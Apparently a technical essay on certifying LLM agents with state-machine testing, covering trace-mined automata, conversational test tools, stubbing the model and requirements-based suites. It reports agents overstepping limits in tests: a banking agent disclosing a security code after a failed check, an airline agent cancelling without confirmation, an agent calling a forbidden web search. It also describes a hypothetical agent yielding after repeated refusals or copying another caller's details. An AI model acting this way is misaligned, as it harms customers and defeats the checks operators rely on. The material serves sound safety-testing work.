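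A more basic limit is that recorded runs are positive examples, which show what the agent has done but not what it cannot do. If two agents differ only in that one gives in after 20 refusals, their logs will be the same until a customer is refused 20 times. The researchers cite a 1967 theorem by Gold, which implies that no algorithm can identify every finite state machine from positive examples alone, however many it receives.

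They do prove that their method recovers its own, simpler target. If each of the r transitions appears in at least a share p of runs, then (1/p) × ln(r/δ) independent runs are enough to see them all with probability 1 − δ. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, p = 1% and δ = 5%, this is 693 runs. The calculation doesn't cover transitions that appear in fewer than 1% of runs. In that dataset, rare commands kept adding states until about the 1,200th run, so the number of states found can still rise after staying flat for hundreds of runs.

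### Keeping more of the history

The same label can mean different things at different points in a run, and some algorithms try to recover the difference. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) records 20 runs of an agent on each task and builds a Markov chain from them. Each state has a label, and each transition has a probability.

A language model writes the labels in three stages. It first reads the runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and their results. It then merges categories that mean the same thing. Finally, it rereads each run and labels the action and result in every step. Developers therefore don't have to design the labels by hand, though a mislabelled step can create or hide a state.

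The algorithm Alergia then arranges the labelled runs in a tree and merges points whose continuations look statistically alike. Two points with the same label can stay separate if different things tend to happen next. In the cancellation agent's logs, a "yes" after ask-confirm and a "yes" after a greeting could become different states, whereas merging by last label would always combine them.

Twenty runs are few for this purpose. A branch that the agent takes in 10% of runs has a 12% chance of never appearing, and one that it takes in 1% has an 82% chance. Small samples also make it hard to tell states apart. Alergia keeps two points separate only if the shares of runs that continue in a given way differ by more than

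√(½ × ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of visits and α sets how cautious the test is. *Automata from Agent Traces* used α = 0.005. At that setting, the threshold for two points with ten visits each is 1.09, and no two shares can differ by more than 1. The algorithm would merge the points even if the agent always asked for confirmation after one and never after the other.

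With more runs, the threshold falls and Alergia separates more states. *Automata from Agent Traces* reports this pattern on its larger datasets, where Alergia sometimes kept several times as many states as the merge by last label. The number of states therefore depends partly on how much data the tester collected. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use their chains to summarize observed strategies so that people can explain and audit agents, and the method suits that purpose. A transition missing from a chain means only that the agent did not take it in those runs.

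### Exploring an agent by chat

AGENTEVAL, Lin and colleagues' testing tool, first holds 12 sessions of up to six turns with the agent, or 16 of up to ten turns for a more complicated banking agent. The opening sessions include questions about what the agent can do, ordinary tasks, and a repeat of an earlier request to check whether the response changes. For the remaining sessions, a language model chooses behaviour to test that the earlier ones barely covered.

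Another call to the model labels each reply with an activity, such as asking for confirmation, and the tool links activities that follow one another. The graphs had 30.0 to 42.8 activities on average for the airline, retail and telecom agents, and 95.8 for the banking agent. AGENTEVAL then goes through the graph and generates up to 50 tests that each disturb one step, for example by asking for an action before its prerequisite. Each test first replays the conversation leading to that step, much as a W-method test starts with a sequence from the state cover.

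To score the tool, the researchers gave a separate model each agent's source code, policy and database. They counted boundaries, which are points where the agent must check something before it continues. Over five repetitions, the tests covered an average of 38.8 distinct boundaries for the telecom agent and 46.0 for the airline agent, with the other two in between. Tests written from the same conversations without the graph covered 0.6 to 9.6 fewer per agent, with the smallest difference for the telecom agent and the largest for the airline agent.

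The tests found serious faults. The banking agent read out a card's stored security code after the caller had given the wrong one, and the airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation. The tests also raised false alarms in 3% to 7% of the runs in which the agent behaved correctly. With at most 50 tests per agent, that is roughly one to three false alarms, about as many as the 1.2 to 3.2 faults per agent that the researchers confirmed by hand. The scoring model counted 81 faults detected by the boundary tests, but the researchers could confirm only 43.

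Lin and colleagues also tested with planted faults. When they altered one rule in an agent's policy, the tests detected 28.0 of 32 changes on average. When they made a tool return or write wrong data, the tests detected 17.0 of 29. Some agents worked out the right value despite the broken tool, and others noticed the problem and transferred the customer to a person. A judge who reads only the chat also cannot detect a wrong refund that the agent reports as correct.

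Lin and colleagues aim for "effective testing rather than exhaustive learning", and point out that a conversational agent does not answer the queries that L* needs. They test each agent's boundaries in under two hours on average, including the exploration, whereas the repeated W-method suite for the cancellation agent at k = 2 would take 33 days. They save time by leaving most sequences untried. No test lasts more than ten turns, so none could expose the agent that gives in after 20 refusals.

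### Does the harness shape behaviour more than the model does?

*Automata from Agent Traces* gives more hope for certification. Its three *τ²-Bench* datasets contain runs by four models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). For each dataset, a single state machine built from all four models' runs could follow every step of each model's held-out runs. The researchers conclude that behaviour within these task suites is "shaped more by the deployment harness than by the LLM", where the harness includes the tools, prompts and tasks as well as the program code. If they are right, a developer who changed the model would keep most of the state machine.

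The pooled machine is a lenient test because every model contributed to it. A stricter test builds a machine from one model's runs and replays another model's runs on it. The average share of steps the machine could follow fell from 100% to 96.2% for the airline agent, 97.2% for the retail agent and 99.0% for the telecom agent. The models still overlap a great deal, but even a single unfamiliar step may be consequential, such as cancelling an order. Warning signs of failure also worked less well across models, with an average score of 0.877 on the same model and 0.786 on a different one.

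Much of the overlap follows from how the researchers label the runs. All four models had the same tools, and each tool call is labeled with the tool's name, so the models could hardly produce different states. They could differ in which step follows which, but the machine's current state depends only on the last label. A model that asks for confirmation in every session and one that sometimes skips it can therefore produce the same set of transitions, especially if all customer messages share a label.

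The comparison also needs an experiment that changes the harness while keeping the model fixed. The nearest result in the paper comes from replaying runs from one dataset on a machine built from another. These machines followed between 0% and 51% of the steps, but the datasets differ in tasks, tools and labels all at once. Lin and colleagues' altered policies come closer to the needed experiment, since they changed one rule while the model stayed the same. The agent's behaviour usually changed enough for a test to detect, which supports the view that prompts matter a lot but does not show that the model matters less.

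The fixed tasks also limit the conclusion. The logs show only behaviour that some task provokes, so four models can look identical in them and still respond differently to a twentieth request, or to a context that the harness has just summarised. A state limit has to cover those situations too.

The idea is most plausible for steps that the code enforces. If the harness blocks the cancellation tool until it has recorded a "yes", that order will hold for every model, including untested ones. But then the tester can read the rule in the code and take the limit from there instead of inferring it from runs.

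## Certifying the workflow code around the model

When code enforces a step, a tester can check that code without calling the model at all. Suppose the shop rebuilds the cancellation agent so that the model only interprets messages. For each message, it returns one of three labels: the customer has identified themselves (i), asked to cancel (c) or said yes (y). Logging out is a button (x). The harness chooses every action, using two yes-or-no variables that start out false:

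| Input | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| i | sets `is_verified` to true and `is_pending` to false, outputs verified |
| c | if `is_verified` is true, sets `is_pending` to true and outputs ask-confirm; otherwise outputs ask-ID |
| y | if `is_pending` is true, cancels the order, sets `is_pending` to false and outputs cancelled; otherwise outputs nothing-pending |
| x | sets both variables to false, outputs goodbye |

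A third variable, `was_greeted`, makes the harness omit the greeting after its first message to a caller. The model's reply is now another input to the harness, a Mealy machine specified by the cancellation table.

### Replacing the model with a stub

A stub is test code that replaces a real component and returns the outputs the tester has scripted. For the test iciy, the stub returns i, c, i and y, regardless of the prompts it receives, and the tester compares the harness's four actions with the table.

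This makes most of the W-method's assumptions easy to meet. The tester resets the harness by starting a new copy with a stand-in database. Because the harness is ordinary code, it is deterministic once the tester fixes the clock and any random numbers. The set of inputs is finite if the harness accepts only the listed labels and treats everything else, such as garbled text or a timeout, as a single "invalid reply" label.

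The stub can also return replies that a real model rarely gives, such as y before the customer has written anything. Any model's replies reach the harness as a sequence of these labels, and a complete suite covers all such sequences. The certificate therefore holds for every model, and it would remain valid after a forced move from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 5.5, as long as the harness stayed the same.

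The certificate does not cover the prompts the harness sends. Each prompt contains the conversation so far, so if the tester counted its text as an output, every new conversation would lead to a new state. The suite therefore records only the harness's actions. A harness that left the customer's latest message out of the prompt would pass, so the code that builds prompts needs its own tests.

### A state bound from the source code

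Three yes-or-no variables have eight combinations, so the harness has at most eight states if nothing else affects its later behavior. The specification has three states, so k ≤ 5. With four inputs, the W-method's formula gives at most 32,766 sequences. Running them would take nearly four days with a live model, but less than three minutes with a harness that handles 1,000 inputs per second.

The bound is reliable only if the list of variables is complete. A reviewer has to look for anything else the harness keeps between inputs and uses to choose an action, including database fields, files and caches inside libraries. One overlooked counter can add more states than the suite allows for.

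The reviewer can also shrink the test suite by proving more about the code. For example, a cancellation is never pending for an unverified caller, because the harness sets `is_pending` to true only for a verified caller and clears both variables at logout.

| What the reviewer can show | Most states | k | Sequences in the formula | Inputs to send | Time at 1,000 inputs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
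| There are four yes-or-no variables | 16 | 13 | 2.1 billion | 21.6 billion | 250 days |
| There are three | 8 | 5 | 32,766 | 165,888 | 3 minutes |
| There are three, and nothing is pending for an unverified caller | 6 | 3 | 2,046 | 7,808 | 8 seconds |
| There are three, and `was_greeted` affects only the wording | 4 | 1 | 126 | 328 | under a second |
| There are three, `was_greeted` affects only the wording, and nothing is pending for an unverified caller | 3 | 0 | 30 | 62 | under a second |

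A fourth variable makes the suite impractical unless the reviewer can rule out some combinations. Adding an input enlarges the suite less than adding a variable. For k = 5, a fifth input label, for invalid replies, raises the number of sequences given by the formula from 32,766 to 117,186.

A tester who can set and read the variables directly can skip the W-method and send each of the four inputs from each of the eight combinations of their values, which takes only 32 checks. The tester matches each combination to a state in the table (verified with nothing pending is V, for instance) and checks the output and the next combination. The W-method needs only the number of states, so it also works on a finished build whose variables the tester cannot reach. Both approaches fail if the reviewer has missed a variable.

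### Code that breaks the bound

Some harnesses choose the next step from the model's free text. If the code transfers a customer to a person whenever the reply contains the word "complaint", the input labels must separate replies with that word from replies without it. Representative inputs, as Huang and Peleska define them, require a known finite list of conditions and output functions, which a reviewer can copy from the source code in this example. If the harness instead calls a second language model to route the customer, there is no condition to copy, and the stub must supply that model's answer too.

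When workflow code routes on the conversation history, the feasibility of complete testing depends on how much of that history the code must track. Checking whether the customer has ever mentioned a lawyer adds one yes-or-no fact to the state. But code that detects repetition by comparing each new message with all the earlier ones can behave differently for every set of earlier messages, which can create too many states to test.

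Counters also vary in how many values they can take. A counter that triggers a lock after three failed identifications needs only four. One that tracks the difference between requests and completed cancellations has no limit, because the difference can keep growing. The token count that triggers summarising can take 200,000 values. If it affects only the prompt, the tester can leave it out of the bound, as with `was_greeted`, although the summary may still mislead the model.

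The bound on the number of states can fail if the model can write the variables that control the workflow. Many agents keep a plan or task list that the model edits and the harness reads back. The stub can return each stage name in turn if the model must pick the next stage from a fixed list, but the tester has no finite list of states if the plan is free text that the code interprets.

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* describes an extreme case, in which the model's reply is a program that the harness runs without imposing a fixed order of steps. The paper proves that from a suitable starting state, the model can set up any computable workflow. Each of six models solved at least 12 of 32 command-line tasks this way. A test of that harness could certify only that it runs programs correctly. The shop could still put the check inside the cancellation function, because a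 model-written program can affect the outside world only through functions the user provides.

### Workflows that remember data

The cancellation table leaves out order numbers. A stream X-machine handles such data by adding a memory to a finite state machine. Gheorghe and Stannett (2014), in *Integration Testing of Heterotic Systems*, define it with a finite set of states, a memory that may have infinitely many values, and a finite set of processing functions. Each function φ takes the current memory m and an input, and returns an output and a new memory m′:

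φ(m, input) = (output, m′).

The next state depends on the current state and on which function has just run. In the cancellation harness, the memory would hold the customer's orders and the number of the order awaiting confirmation. One function asks for confirmation and stores the number, and another cancels the order with that number. The machine still has three states, however many orders the shop has.

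To test an X-machine, the tester first ignores the memory and treats the function names as the inputs of an ordinary state machine. The W-method produces sequences of these names, and the tester translates each sequence into real inputs that trigger those functions. For example, "verify, ask for confirmation, cancel" becomes a matching email address, a request to cancel order 1182, and a "yes".

Gheorghe and Stannett note that comparing two machines with unrestricted memory is uncomputable in general, so the method imposes conditions on the design:

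- **Determinism.** In any state, at most one function can respond to a given input and memory.
- **Completeness.** Whatever the memory contains, some input triggers each function.
- **Distinguishable outputs.** The output shows which function ran.

When a customer has no orders left, no input can trigger the confirmation question, so the completeness condition fails. The same problem made the earlier suite fail on a test account with a single order. The designer can solve it by adding an input that works only in tests. If two functions both reply "Done", logging each function's name makes their outputs distinguishable.

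The tester also assumes that the implementation uses the same functions as the specification, or others from a known finite set, and estimates how many extra states the implementation has. The suite then certifies that the functions run in the right sequence, but not that each function is correct, so it takes a separate test to catch a cancellation function that picks the wrong order from memory.

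Gheorghe and Stannett wrote for systems that combine very different technologies, such as a silicon chip and living cells. One component acts, and the other interprets the result and controls what the first does next, much as a harness does with a model. They warn that testing each component alone is not enough, because some behaviour depends on how the two interact. But their method needs a formal model of both components, and nobody has one for a language model. If the tester treated the model's judgement as a processing function, the proof would require that function to come from a known set. Treating the model's reply as an input requires no assumption about how the model produced it.

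### Testing a single requirement

A shop may care much less about a wrong greeting than about an unauthorised cancellation. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (Huang and Peleska, 2021) gives test suites that certify chosen requirements instead of the whole specification. An elementary requirement R(q, x, Z) covers one transition. After any input sequence that takes the specification to state q, the implementation must respond to input x with an output in the set Z. Z contains the specified output and any deviations the tester considers acceptable. In the paper's example, a train's speed monitor should apply the service brakes, but applying the emergency brakes is acceptable because it also slows the train.

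For the cancellation harness, "no cancellation without a pending confirmation" becomes 11 elementary requirements, one for every transition except input y in state P. Each permits any output other than cancelled. If the tester wrote one requirement for each of the 12 transitions and permitted only the specified output, the requirements together would amount to full equivalence, as Huang and Peleska prove.

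Huang and Peleska offer two kinds of test suite. An implementation that passes an exhaustive suite meets the requirement, but one that fails may do so because of an unrelated fault. Only implementations that violate the requirement fail a complete suite. Huang and Peleska recommend exhaustive suites for practical use because complete suites are usually larger. In their evaluation, exhaustive suites took 20% to 60% less effort than testing for full equivalence.

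Such a saving does not remove the exponential growth in k. A combination lock with five extra states could make an unauthorised cancellation when it receives its secret. The policy allows a cancellation after only 120 of the 4,096 possible secrets, so a suite for this one requirement must still catch locks with the other 3,976.

Krafczyk's doctoral thesis, *Complete property-oriented testing* (2024), extends this kind of testing to systems with finitely many internal states but possibly infinite sets of inputs and outputs. It states requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for how events may follow one another. One such requirement is that no cancellation occurs after any logout until the harness has asked for confirmation again.

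One of the thesis's two methods builds on black-box checking, which combines learning with testing:

1. A learning algorithm such as L* builds a hypothesis.
2. A program called a model checker searches the hypothesis for a run that breaks the requirement.
3. If it finds one, the tester tries the run on the real system. Either the system breaks the requirement too, or its different response corrects the hypothesis.
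4. If the hypothesis meets the requirement, a complete suite checks whether the system matches it. Any mismatch also corrects the hypothesis.

The last step needs an upper bound on the number of states, which nobody has for a black-box agent. Static analysis can supply one for a harness by examining the code, without running it, to extract the internal states, the conditions on inputs and the assignments to variables. The method then amounts to a proof or disproof that this piece of code meets the requirement.

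### Why coverage proves less

Developers more often measure coverage, the share of the code or workflow diagram that their tests have exercised. Full coverage is far easier to reach than completeness. Suppose a programmer leaves out the instruction that sets `is_pending` to false when a caller identifies themselves. A single session, cyicyx, runs every line of the faulty harness and takes both branches of every condition, yet all six outputs are correct. The W-method's test iciy reveals the fault. A coverage tool cannot detect a missing line. It also counts a line as tested after it runs once, whatever state the harness was in.

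*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers at BMW and Amazon Web Services test agents with scripted model replies. They record each step of a session and write assertions that check, for instance, whether the agent called the right tool. In one test of a driver-assistance agent, scripted replies take the conversation through a vehicle check. The real model generates the replies once the driver asks for winter tyres, and the test passes if the agent looks up appointments and books one for the tyres.

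Kohl and colleagues' tests covered 96% of this agent's code, missing one of 136 statements and testing six branches only in part. They acknowledge that such tests can't detect every error, even with full coverage. Developers write each script for a situation they thought of. A program, however, can generate the 20,480 scripts of the k = 5 suite from the table, and the same kind of stub could play them.

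In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) measure coverage of the workflow instead of the code. They draw diagrams of each workflow from its source code, whereas Lin and colleagues mine their graphs from conversations. They studied ten workflows built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for connecting several agents. The diagrams list 403 items to test: 49 agents, 65 permissions to use a tool, 248 restrictions on tool use and 41 routes for handing work from one agent to another.

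The tests used stand-in tools but kept the real model, GPT-4.1-mini, so each test needed a customer message that would lead the model to take a particular step. A second program wrote a message, observed the result and tried again, up to five times. In one workflow, an assistant was supposed to hand Spanish speakers to a colleague. It answered the first three messages itself and handed the customer over only when the fourth asked for someone who could help in Spanish. Overall, the tests exercised 45 of the 65 permissions and 31 of the 41 routes, and took almost eleven hours.

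With a stub in place of the model, a tester could request every handoff and every tool directly, including the 248 forbidden combinations, to check whether the code blocks the forbidden ones. The live tests measured whether the model attempts them, which it did in 23 of the 248 cases. In one, a request for recent viral posts led a social-media agent to call a web search it had no permission to use. Kahani and Bagherzadeh say that even full coverage would not guarantee correct or safe behaviour. Full coverage requires only one successful test of each item, so a restriction that holds at the start of a session might fail after a logout.

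Some developers already check a harness's state machine more thoroughly. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of research agents that records claims and evidence in a ledger. Ordinary code controls how each record's status may change, for example from supported to stale. Kumar and colleagues checked this code on all 107 ordered pairs of states, and it matched the documented rules every time. They also ran 150 episodes of random operations, in which the ledger accepted 4,582 of 4,611 operations and correctly rejected the other 29.

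The random operations exercised 44 of the 48 transitions in the tables, so they provided no evidence about the other four. A complete suite is designed to try every transition. The check of all pairs covers single steps thoroughly, but it proves conformance over long sequences only if the recorded status is the whole state. The check also exposed mistakes in the specification. The first version prohibited moves out of "stale" and from supported to unsupported, but legitimate operations produced both. Kumar and colleagues corrected the rules, but caution that agreement between code and tables does not show that the tables are right.

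Of these tools, an alpha version of a library from Stately, which makes state-machine software, comes closest to a completeness proof. Stately's *Testing and verification* describes how the library explores an agent's state machine with canned model replies. In one example, the tester checks whether a refund agent can ever issue an illegal payout. The library tries five amounts around the $100 approval limit, along with successful, unsuccessful and failed order lookups. It reports that the illegal payout state is unreachable and that the search was complete, so the result is a proof for the values supplied.

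The search is incomplete if the tester omits a possible reply or if an event contains a free-text field without listed values. It is also incomplete if the chat never ends, because the search stops after a set number of steps, eight by default. An upper bound on the number of states, taken from the source code, can solve this last problem. A harness with eight states can reach any reachable state within seven inputs, so if a full search to that depth finds no forbidden state, the harness cannot reach one.

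By default, Stately's search also leaves out events that arrive while the harness is waiting for the model. Suppose a customer says yes and logs out before the model replies. The next caller identifies themselves and asks to cancel, and then the model's late reply, y, arrives. The table specifies a cancellation for the sequence x, i, c, y, so the harness cancels the new caller's order and still passes the suite. To catch this, the tester needs a separate input for late replies, and the specification should require the harness to discard them.

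### What the code can guarantee about a cancellation

If the cancellation harness passes the k = 5 suite, the tester can certify this:

> This version of the harness calls the cancellation tool only when it receives y, and only if it has already asked a caller recorded as verified to confirm, with no identification, logout or cancellation since. This holds for every sequence of the inputs i, c, y and x, provided that the harness is deterministic and only its three listed variables affect its actions.

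The certificate holds for sequences of any length and for any model. If an agent tries to cancel the order after 20 refusals, the tool call will fail, because the harness answers the 21st cancellation request from an unverified caller with ask-ID, just as it answered the first. The certificate matters only if the model cannot change the order without passing the harness's check. If the model also has a tool that edits the database, it can cancel an order without that check.

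The certificate does not cover whether the customer really confirmed. If a customer answers the confirmation question with "yes, but would I lose my points?", the model may return y, and the harness then cancels the order as specified. The tester can estimate how often this happens by giving the model many such messages. The shop can avoid the problem by making confirmation a button that the harness reads directly, so that y records what the customer pressed.

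Identification has the same weakness. After 20 refusals, the model might return i for a caller who has given no details, and the harness would record that caller as verified. Requiring the model to supply an email address and zip code that match a customer record only partly helps. If the previous caller's details are still in the context, the model could copy them, and the database lookup would succeed. A form that sends the details straight to the harness prevents this, because the model plays no part in identifying the caller.
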